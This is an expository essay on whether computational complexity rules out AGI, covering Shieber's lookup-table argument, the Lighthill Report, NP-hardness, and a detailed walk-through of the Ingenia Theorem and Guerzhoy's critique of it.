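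The pamphlet is small because it exploits the structure of arithmetic. A machine of feasible size needs the same kind of compression, with a short procedure replacing an enormous list of answers, to behave well across a vast range of situations. Size limits therefore count against the lookup table, but they make success by any other design more impressive. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's formula, a lookup table of that size would cover about 44 characters of open conversation, or nine words. Models now converse for an hour or more, so they can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations.

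It is less clear how much intelligence this demonstrates, because compression rules out only the least intelligent of many ways to produce good behaviour. Block pointed out that a machine might combine a modest table with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's and do about as well as a bored or distracted person. He also imagined a computer that predicts someone's behaviour by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. That machine needs no exponentially large table, yet Block thought it would not be intelligent. Shieber claims only to have defeated the argument from memorisation, and leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test succeeds.

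Any conversation a person could have in a lifetime is finite, so a finite table could contain suitable replies to all of it. A computer program could therefore converse like a person in principle. A sceptic has to argue that every such program would be too large or too slow, or that nobody could find one that isn't. Van Rooij and colleagues argue the latter, on the grounds that learning human behaviour from data is intractable.

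### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

An earlier argument from sheer numbers damaged AI research. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. He spent two months on the survey, which the council published with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). British academics then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

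Lighthill named one general cause for the field's disappointments, the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster, so a program that has to search the combinations soon runs out of time. Researchers' ingenious programs for toy worlds, such as coloured blocks on a table, worked only when people had put in a great deal of knowledge about that particular world, and general methods failed as problems grew. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Handwriting recognition seemed completely out of reach, and machine translation had achieved very little despite enormous spending.

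John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. A chess program, for example, can ignore most of the possible lines of play and concentrate on the promising ones. McCarthy was cautious too. Lighthill had put chess programs at the level of an "experienced amateur", and McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise what players call chess ideas. He also lost a £250 bet that there would be better programs by 1978.

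In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly through search. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using pruning and a scoring system that grandmasters had helped to tune. It won without the general ability to handle chess ideas that McCarthy had thought necessary, and more computing power helped, contrary to what one would expect from Lighthill's diagnosis.

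Go was a harder test, because its board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and nobody had found a good way to write rules for scoring them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using neural networks to judge positions and choose which moves to examine. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone, learned by playing itself, and beat the earlier program 100 games to none. Lighthill had regarded the dependence of heuristics on human experience as a serious setback for AI, but in Go, at least, a program could learn them without it.

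Lighthill was partly right about language. He noted that programs could use language only when they stored very detailed knowledge of the subject, and modern language models do learn from an immense amount of human writing. He didn't foresee that a machine could extract that knowledge from text without programmers entering it by hand. Translation and speech recognition are now everyday products, and AI systems solve research-level problems in mathematics. His doubts about robots with human dexterity have held up better.

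His diagnosis of the programs he saw was largely correct, and many of their methods never scaled. But he wrongly treated the failure of those methods as evidence about the problems themselves. Combinatorial explosion affects a particular procedure, and a different procedure for the same problem may try far fewer combinations.

### What a hardness proof leaves open

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is much stronger evidence than Lighthill had, because, if P ≠ NP, it applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the problem exactly as the proof defines it. For example, mathematicians have proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P ≠ NP. Programs still beat every human player. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the programs play on a board of fixed size,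 don't play perfectly, and meet positions that arise in games rather than the hardest ones a mathematician could construct.

Gwern Branwen collects many such gaps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay answering writers such as Ramez Naam, who argues that AI won't improve itself explosively. Naam reasons that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. AGI could be feasible even if Naam is right about explosive self-improvement, but Branwen's replies about complexity apply more widely.

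Branwen's best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, yet programs have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Closing the remaining gap can take an enormous amount of computation, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it. Branwen adds that engineers can also change the problem, such as by painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow. Floridi counts such enveloping against a machine's intelligence, but it is a legitimate solution if the only question is whether a task is feasible.

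Growth rates are also a poor guide to how long a problem of a particular size will take. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, gives the example of a method that needs 2ⁿ steps. At 1,000 steps a second, it takes 12 days when *n* is 30 and 35 millennia when *n* is 50. Both figures are correct, but a leading supercomputer would finish the second job in about a millisecond. Whether the growth rate matters therefore depends on which sizes people need.

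Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation and might plausibly limit human brains too. If computationalism is true and people do something quickly, then either the task is tractable or they perform it imperfectly. A machine can likewise perform a tractable task, or perform an intractable one imperfectly.

Hardness results still matter. Branwen lists ways a hard problem may turn out to be manageable, but someone still has to show that one of them works in the case at hand. Typical cases can also be hard. Modern cryptography, for example, relies on problems that appear to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

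Approximation can also fail, as the travelling salesman problem shows. On a map of *n* cities where roads join only some pairs, it is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip can visit every city once using only those roads. Suppose the distance between two cities is 1 if a road joins them and 1,000*n* if none does. If the round trip exists, its length is *n*, and any route that uses even one missing road is more than 1,000 times as long. A fast method guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the best route would therefore reveal whether the round trip exists, so even this very rough guarantee is as hard to achieve as an exact answer. The world tour can be approximated more easily because, with real distances, a direct journey is never longer than a detour.

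Van Rooij has pressed this point against other cognitive scientists. Supporters of Bayesian models, which describe thinking as weighing hypotheses by their probability, often conceded that the exact calculations were intractable but said that the brain approximates them. In their 2011 paper "Bayesian intractability is not an ailment that approximation can cure", van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham pointed out that, for the general form of these models, approximate answers can be intractable too, so a vague appeal to approximation isn't enough.

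In her 2015 paper, van Rooij suggests a more constructive response to an intractable theory of some human ability, which is to look for narrower versions that are tractable and still cover the real ability. The original theory may be wrong only because it is too general. It may correctly describe what people do but also require answers in countless cases that no person could handle. For anyone who hopes to build AGI, the equivalent task is to find restrictions that remove the hardness but keep the full range of problems that people can solve. A sceptic who relies on a hardness proof has to show that no such restrictions exist.

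## The proof that learning human behaviour from data is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues published a hardness proof specifically about AGI, which they named the Ingenia Theorem, in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in September 2024. It concerns the way companies now try to build AGI, by training a system on examples of what people do. If the theorem applies to these efforts, no learning method can produce AGI this way in a realistic amount of time.

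Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast way to learn human behaviour would also give a fast way to solve a certain puzzle about strings of bits. Hirahara (2022) had already shown in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this puzzle is NP-hard. So if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, there is no fast way to learn human behaviour.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who wants to build AGI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can. Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing examples of what people do in different situations, and these contain no measurement errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Real developers have worse data. They collect much of it from the internet, and they often don't know who produced an item or in what situation.

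Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists, which follows from computationalism, and that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. They therefore prove that it is hard to find a program that behaves like a person, though running one might be easy.

The standard for success is very low, too low for a practical product. The learning method needs only a small chance of producing an acceptable program, and an acceptable program needs to behave like a person only slightly more often than one that picks its behaviour at random.

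Van Rooij and colleagues assume these favourable conditions because, if the task is intractable even then, it can only be harder for real engineers with messy data and limited budgets. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) disputes this because the formal version of the task also makes Dr. Ingenia's job harder in one respect, by requiring the method to cope with data unlike anything people produce.

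### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues call the formal version AI-by-Learning. It runs as follows.

*Given:* a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the randomness in the sampling, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

for a situation s drawn from D.

| Symbol | Meaning |
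|---|---|
| D | The distribution that supplies the examples, each a pair of a situation s and a behaviour b |
| n | The length of a situation as a string of zeros and ones; complicated situations need a larger n |
| B | All the behaviours that a program could output |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that people may display in situation s |
| K | The greatest length the program may have, or the memory available to store it |
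| δ(n) | The lowest acceptable probability that the method finds a good enough program |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program has to beat chance |

The expression |Bₛ| / |B| is the share of all behaviours that are acceptable in a given situation, and so the probability that a random choice would be acceptable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display ten of them in any one situation. A random choice is then human-like 1% of the time. If ε(n) is 0.1%, Dr. Ingenia succeeds with a program that is human-like 1.1% of the time.

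δ(n) and ε(n) may be any *non-negligible* functions. A function is non-negligible if, for some fixed power d, it is at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. It can shrink as situations get longer, as 1/n or 1/n³ does, but it cannot shrink exponentially, as 1/2ⁿ does. This matters for the proof because repeating a method can make up for a low chance of success if that chance is non-negligible. A method that works one time in n will probably succeed at least once in a small multiple of n attempts, whereas one that works one time in 2ⁿ would need exponentially many.

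Dr. Ingenia may choose what kind of program to look for, such as neural networks of a certain design. The only condition is that it be at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines, which rules out programs too crude to capture human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia can also raise K by buying more memory, but some limit always applies.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The puzzle that Hirahara showed to be hard goes by the name Perfect-vs-Chance in the paper. The solver receives a number k and a source of examples. Each example consists of a string x of n bits and a label y, which is either 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that exactly one of two things is true:

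- *The perfect case:* an efficient program of length at most k gives the right label every time.
- *The chance case:* no program of length at most k gives the right label with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The solver has to say which. In this formula δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the function δ(n) above. The bound allows a short program to do slightly better than a coin toss, but by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as n grows. (Guerzhoy misprints it as 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, which allows a far smaller advantage.)

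Van Rooij and colleagues admit that the puzzle is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human thought. They use it only because its difficulty carries over to AI-by-Learning.

Telling perfect performance from chance is hard because the solver has only the examples, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible programs of 500 bits, before counting other lengths. A program that is nearly right may also score no better than guessing. Suppose the bits are random and the label is 1 whenever the bits in positions 3, 17 and 802 add up to an odd number. A program that uses only positions 3 and 17 gets exactly half the labels right. The solver therefore can't start with a rough guess and improve it step by step.

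For rules of this kind, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a set of positions that fits all the examples. Hirahara's hard cases use such rules, and he notes that finding one that fits is easy. The hard part is deciding whether a *short* program also fits. Any such rule can be written in about n bits, one per position to record whether it counts, so these cases always have a fitting program of roughly that length. The puzzle is difficult only when k is smaller.

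Hirahara proved that deciding whether such a short program exists is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for about thirty years. The result is slightly stronger than van Rooij and colleagues need, because in the chance case even programs somewhat longer than k do no better than the bound allows, however long they run.

### From the learner to the puzzle

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that somebody has a learning method that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

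1. Set K equal to k and run the learner on the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If the best program does clearly better than half, answer that this is the perfect case. Otherwise, answer that it is the chance case.

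There are only two behaviours here and one of them is right, so the chance level in AI-by-Learning is 1/2.

In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so the learner's guarantee applies. Each run produces, with probability at least δ(n), a program that beats 1/2 by at least ε(n). Enough runs will almost certainly produce at least one such program, and the test on fresh examples will identify it. The program doesn't have to be perfect, because even a slight advantage over 1/2 is enough to rule out the chance case.

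In the chance case, no program of the permitted length beats 1/2 by more than the tiny amount in the bound. The learner's guarantee therefore no longer applies, and the learner may produce anything. If it exceeds its usual running time, the solver can stop it. Whatever it produces can do well on the test only by luck, and a long enough test makes that very unlikely. The test must use fresh examples because a program could otherwise score well by storing answers it had already seen.

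Running the learner, testing its programs and counting the results all take polynomial time, so the whole procedure is a fast method for solving an NP-hard problem. If no such method exists, the learner can't exist either.

The puzzle's examples have nothing to do with people, so the argument works only if the learner can handle whatever data it receives. According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix assumes a mechanism that learns "regardless of the distribution". His main objection is that human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution.

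### A worked example

If the strings are 1,000 bits long, enough for 125 characters of text at eight bits each, and the δ in the puzzle's bound is 0.5, then n^(1−δ) is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6, and 1/2^31.6 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the chance case, the best short program is right at most 50.00000003% of the time.

Suppose the learner is guaranteed to achieve an advantage of ε(n) = 1/n. At this length, it must produce a program that is right 50.1% of the time, an advantage more than three million times the maximum in the chance case. The solver can set the pass mark halfway, at 50.05%, and needs a test long enough that a program rarely passes or fails by luck.

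Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives the number of examples needed. The probability that a program's score on N random examples exceeds its true success rate by *t* or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to scores that are too low by *t* or more. Here *t* is 0.0005. With ten million examples, the probability of a misleading score is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so about that many are enough to tell 50.1% from 50% with less than a 1% chance of error.

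The learner may also fail on most of its runs. If δ(n) is also 1/n, each run has a one in a thousand probability of success, and it takes about 4,600 runs to have a 99% chance of at least one success. This many runs create a new difficulty in the chance case, because if each of 4,600 worthless programs had a 1% chance of passing, about 46 would pass. Lengthening the test to 27 million examples per program reduces the probability that any of them passes to below 1%. The solver then needs about 1.2 × 10¹¹ test examples in total, which is well within reach of a modern computer if each program runs quickly.

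The procedure also stays manageable for longer strings, as the following figures for the same choices of δ and ε(n) show.

| n | Largest advantage in the chance case | Advantage the learner must reach | Examples to test one program with 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.001 | 0.01 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | about 10 million |
| 10,000 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0001 | about 1 billion |

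Making the strings ten times as long makes each test take about a hundred times as long, so testing time grows polynomially, roughly as n². As the strings get longer, the advantage in the chance case falls much faster than the advantage the learner must reach, so anyone who has the learner can separate the two cases more easily.

The example's figures all concern the computation needed to turn a learner into a solver for the puzzle, and this computation must be small for the contradiction to work. They don't measure how long it would take to train an AI system. The theorem doesn't give a figure for that either, and only implies that, for any learning method, the computation required must eventually outgrow every polynomial on some source of data.

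### What "intractable" assumes

The proofs by Hirahara and by van Rooij and colleagues show that these problems are NP-hard, but concluding that they are intractable requires a further assumption. The usual one is P ≠ NP, but it isn't quite enough here, because the procedure above relies on random samples, and Hirahara's proof also uses randomness to translate known NP-hard problems into the puzzle. The theorem therefore has to assume that no *randomised* algorithm, even one that occasionally gives a wrong answer, can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

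This assumption is formally stronger than P ≠ NP, since a randomised algorithm can do anything that an ordinary one can and might do more. The difference probably doesn't matter, though. Most complexity theorists suspect that randomness never makes an intractable problem tractable, and if they are right, the two assumptions are equivalent.

As of late 2026, nobody has published a proof or a refutation of the assumption, and learning theorists continue to build on assumptions of this type. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) shows that a restricted class of circuits is hard to learn if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, which says that a standard NP-hard problem takes exponential time, is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

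The limit on program length matters because Hirahara's result does not cover *improper learning*, in which the learner may return a program of any form that runs in polynomial time. He calls it an outstanding open question whether learning is NP-hard when the learner may return programs much larger than the one that generated the data, and he describes a serious obstacle to proving it by common methods. Four years later, Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, proved NP-hardness results for learning that still depend on unproved assumptions. Theorists have known since 1984, however, that improper learning is also intractable if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The Ingenia Theorem could therefore probably keep its conclusion without the limit K, given additional assumptions.

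All of these results leave open how hard typical cases are. Theorists have not shown that hardness in the worst case implies hardness on average, or that hardness on average would be enough for cryptography. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima describe it as a long-standing open question whether hardness on average implies that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

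### Inevitability and decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues direct the theorem mainly at the claim that AGI is inevitable. They describe building AGI as a search for a human-like program in a vast space of possible programs. Anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice must have a procedure that finds the program in a realistic amount of time whenever it exists. According to the theorem, no such procedure is possible, so in their view the claim that AGI is inevitable contradicts a mathematical result.

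This is a fair reply to anyone who says that more data and computing power are certain to produce AGI. Most predictions are weaker, though, and a search can succeed without a guarantee. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and call it "astronomically unlikely" that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. The theorem doesn't include such a probability, and to get one they have to assume that learning from human behaviour is among the hard cases.

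Van Rooij and colleagues then have to explain why existing systems seem so capable. Companies train their models in weeks or months, so they must be using a tractable method or stopping an intractable one early. Either way, the researchers say, the resulting system can't have solved the learning problem. They call such systems *decoys*, because they look human-like in casual use but differ from people in kind. A method might succeed in very simple situations (small n), but the time and data it needs become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. A system that developers train with limited time and data must therefore make errors, which the researchers say "cannot be contained to be small".

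They also write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much it improves, but the number of errors can be exponentially large even when the error rate is tiny. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, so a program that erred in one in a billion would still be wrong in about 10²⁹² of them.

Their stronger claim is that existing systems fail to meet even the standard in AI-by-Learning and don't capture human behaviour "even approximately". This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of language models. They routinely write things a person might write, but if B contains every possible string of characters, almost all of it is gibberish, and a random choice would almost never produce such text.

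The decoy claim leads to the prediction that rigorous, unbiased tests will show that any AI system behaves differently from people. As support, van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which systems for speech recognition and language looked human-like at first but failed stricter tests. These studies are good evidence about the systems they examined. But the paper adds that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", which makes the prediction difficult to refute. For instance, half of the Finnish judges failed to identify ChatGPT after long conversations, but a defender of the theorem could answer that a typed conversation is not a critical test. For a failed prediction to count against the theory, its supporters would have to say in advance which tests are critical enough.

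Van Rooij and colleagues worry about decoys mainly because of their effect on cognitive science. Some psychologists now treat language models as theories of the mind or use them in place of human participants in experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues oppose what they call *makeism*, the belief that people can build a mind and that building one is enough to explain it. They trace this belief back to early researchers such as Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn and create". Van Rooij and colleagues still want psychologists to use ideas from computer science, for example to check whether a theory of reasoning requires more steps than any brain could carry out. They take this approach themselves in the Ingenia Theorem, drawing conclusions about minds from computationalism without building anything.

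### Building a mind piece by piece

An engineer might accept the theorem and propose building human abilities one at a time, first vision, then language, then planning, and then joining them. Van Rooij and colleagues give two replies.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception as much as to the whole mind, because each of them has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. A chess program works on a fixed board with a few well-defined rules, but a conversation can turn to any subject, and people can reason about anything they can describe.

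They also argue by contradiction. Suppose engineers could build good approximations of all the separate abilities in polynomial time, and could also join these together in polynomial time. The two stages would then be a tractable way of producing human-like behaviour as a whole. The theorem rules this out, so at least one of the stages has to be intractable.

Joining separate programs into one system could be the hard part. A system might have one program for arithmetic, one for small talk and one for reading faces. When a friend with a strained smile asks what half of the rent comes to, the system has to decide which program should respond. The right response might be a number, or a question about whether the friend is short of money. If situations like this are varied enough, learning to make the decision could be as hard as learning human behaviour.

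The logic of the argument is sound, but it adds no new evidence. It takes the theorem as a premise, so any objection to applying the theorem to human behaviour as a whole also applies to the piece-by-piece version. It also doesn't identify which stage would fail, so engineers can't use it to predict whether a particular project will fail. A company could build one system for tax advice and another for translation without contradicting the argument, provided each handled only a limited range of situations.

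### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the theorem's six authors, returned to it in 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind, and against trying to automate cognitive science. They base much of their case on the 2024 result, and summarise what it implies for AGI through machine learning as "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

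The sun has about five billion years left, whereas the 2024 paper discussed the next few decades. The theorem doesn't explain this difference. It describes how the computation needed for learning grows in the worst case, and van Rooij and Guest don't supply the figures needed to calculate a date from that growth rate.

In other respects they became more careful between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, they wrote that decoys "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the article, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June, they changed "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically" and denied only that decoys could do so reliably across all domains. They had already conceded in a footnote to the preprint that AI may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks". This weaker claim is compatible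 with a great deal of success by narrow AI.

They add that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon, and we might likewise have a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly and still be unable to explain how people think. This point holds whether or not the theorem applies to real AI, but it doesn't affect whether AGI is feasible, because a machine can handle a problem without explaining how people would.

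Radboud University, where both of them work, announced the article in much less guarded terms in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. Van Rooij told the university that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and that technology companies won't even get close, whatever resources they use. Both "never" and "human-level" go beyond the theorem, which is about intractability and human-like behaviour.

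## Whether the intractability proof applies to real minds and machines

The Ingenia Theorem is about a learner that must work for any source of examples, but an engineer trying to build AGI only needs one that works for human behaviour. Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved a result about arbitrary data and then drew a conclusion about people. He lists a version of his critique as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and van Rooij and Guest still treated the result as established in their 2026 article.

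### Two distributions with one name

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's task with D as the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The proof needs this broader definition because it feeds the learner strings from an artificial puzzle. A learner might do well on human data but fail on the puzzle. It then couldn't be used to solve the puzzle, so its existence wouldn't lead to a contradiction.

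The difference is easier to see with the two claims side by side:

- *What the theorem establishes:* for every fast learner, there is some source of examples on which it fails.
- *What the conclusion about AGI requires:* on the human source, every fast learner fails.

Every key fails to open some lock, but it doesn't follow that some lock defeats every key.

The thought experiment lets Dr. Ingenia use any learning method and assumes that a program for human behaviour exists. One possible method therefore ignores its examples and prints that program. It runs almost instantly and succeeds perfectly on human data, though it is useless for the puzzle. No real engineer could write this method because nobody knows the program, but a proof of NP-hardness doesn't measure our ignorance of which method to use.

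The distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample them quickly. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij suggest that this restriction is significant. It rules out some sources that no tractable mind could produce, but it still allows sources in which people regularly type ungrammatical nonsense or move their rooks diagonally. It also allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can in practice recover it from the output. Human behaviour is much more structured than this. A model of people's chess moves, for instance, can take the rules of chess for granted.

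Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general. Suppose a host has to draw up a guest list that meets conditions such as "invite at least one of Ann, Ben and Carla" and "don't invite both Ben and Dev". Deciding whether any list meets all the conditions is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if no condition mentions more than two people. In that case, a choice about one guest can force a choice about another, and following these consequences quickly exposes any contradiction. Showing that a particular host's problem is hard therefore requires looking at that host's conditions.

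By the same reasoning, nobody can show that human behaviour is hard to learn without examining it. Guerzhoy says only that nobody has proved whether it is easy or hard to learn. He says the theorem as it stands amounts to a fact computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

### The same proof applied to photographs

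Guerzhoy also gives a quick way to see that the argument has gone wrong. The proof refers to people only in the name of the problem, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet" without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to sort them into 1,000 categories, and the right category was among its five best guesses about 85% of the time. Five random guesses would include it 0.5% of the time. The theorem's standard is only to beat chance by a small margin, so the network met it easily.

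Guerzhoy concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by calling a task intractable, the proof is flawed, or the network somehow solved an intractable problem. He traces the error to the use of one symbol for two distributions. He accepts that the proof can hold for arbitrary data, so the fault is best described as a gap between the formal problem and the main claim.

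Van Rooij and colleagues might object that ImageNet is too simple to count. They allow that a learner may succeed when situations are trivially simple, and a photograph of fixed size is much simpler than a human life. Guerzhoy's second example, which answers this objection, is the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can compute the average for each labelled image and place the cut-off between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. A few hundred varied examples will usually bring the error below 1%. The method works just as well on images of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" this task intractable too.

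These examples show that the proof contains no premise that distinguishes sorting photographs from doing everything a person can do. Anyone who thinks human behaviour is special in this respect has to add such a premise and defend it. The examples don't show that AGI is feasible, since sorting photographs is a much easier task.

### What a learner has to assume

The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited photographs. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors for small patterns, such as edges, everywhere in an image. A detector in its first layer had 363 adjustable weights, whereas a unit connected separately to every value in a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528. Using the same detectors everywhere assumes that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. This assumption is an example of *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in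 tendency to favour some solutions over others.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* explain why every learner needs such a bias. They show that if all possible rules are equally likely, every learning method predicts unseen cases equally well on average.

In an example small enough to check by hand, a forager must learn which mushrooms are poisonous. The mushrooms are red or brown, and spotted or plain. Each of these four kinds may be safe or poisonous, so 16 rules are possible. The forager knows that both brown kinds are safe and that plain red ones are poisonous. Two rules fit these facts. Spotted red mushrooms are poisonous under one and safe under the other, and the forager can't tell from these facts alone which rule is true.

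One forager assumes that at most one feature matters, and so concludes that all red mushrooms are poisonous. A contrarian always predicts the opposite. The table shows under how many rules each would be right about the fourth kind after seeing the other three.

| Forager | The 6 rules where at most one feature matters | The other 10 rules | All 16 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes at most one feature matters | 6 | 2 | 8 |
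| Predicts the opposite | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Over all 16 rules the two foragers tie, as the theorems require. But in a world where poison depends on a single feature, the first forager is always right and the contrarian will soon eat a poisonous mushroom. The advantage grows with the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million kinds of mushroom and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, but in only 42 of those rules does at most one feature matter, so a handful of well-chosen examples can be enough to identify the right one.

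So the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner's success depends on how well its bias fits the source of the data, not that learning fails. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result. If the mixture of tasks can be chosen freely, a system's lowest possible average score equals its score on its worst task. A system that scores 90% on 999 tasks and 10% on one would therefore score 10% by this measure. People would do no better, since everyone is very bad at some task. The paper concludes that a claim about AGI is meaningless unless it specifies the tasks or at least limits them.

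Guerzhoy notes that inductive bias plays no direct part in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. The proof is about computation, whereas the forager lacks information. He raises the subject because any repaired proof would have to deal with it. A learner with the right preferences might quickly find a human-like program even if a blind search would be hopeless. Nobody may ever discover the right preferences for AGI, but nobody has proved this. Following David Hume, Guerzhoy adds that the success of learning from experience is a contingent fact about the universe, so an argument that it must fail for human behaviour needs evidence about our universe.

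A child learns to speak and act like the people nearby within about twenty years. If computationalism is true, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then this learning is a computation that succeeds on human data within realistic limits of time and energy. Children do start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, which is a good reason to think that a suitable bias may be hard to find. But then the difficulty lies in finding the bias, which the theorem doesn't address.

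In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) makes a more ambitious argument from human origins. If people arose by a physical process, and no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. We might not notice how unlikely it was, because observers exist only on planets where it happened. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that something so unlikely happened.

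This argument is less convincing than his original critique because he overlooks a third possibility, that producing intelligent creatures is intractable as a general problem but was manageable in the case evolution faced. He makes the same point with logic puzzles. Evolution also didn't work by sampling human behaviour and imitating it, so its success doesn't bear directly on AI-by-Learning.

### Could part of human behaviour be unlearnable?

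The best way to repair the proof is probably to appeal to how flexible people are. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a person can draw on any belief when facing a new problem, and that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, human behaviour might include every kind of computation, even the unlearnable kinds. The distribution of human behaviour would then be close to arbitrary after all, or at least have an arbitrary part.

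Guerzhoy tests this idea with the one-time pad, a method of encryption. The sender writes the message as zeros and ones, then flips each bit where a secret random string of the same length has a 1. Each bit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message was. If the training data leave out the secret string, no learner can predict what the sender will write, even with faster computers and more examples.

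So part of human behaviour is provably unpredictable. But this doesn't show that AGI is infeasible, because other people can't predict the encrypted message either, and a machine doesn't have to predict it to behave like the sender. The sender might have written any string of the right length, so a machine that printed random bits would be doing just what a person does. If the machine has the secret string, the task is trivial.

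Guerzhoy argues more generally that someone who is allowed to choose which data to hide can make almost anything unlearnable. To repair the proof in a useful way, one would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and of interest in its own right. He sees two obstacles to finding one.

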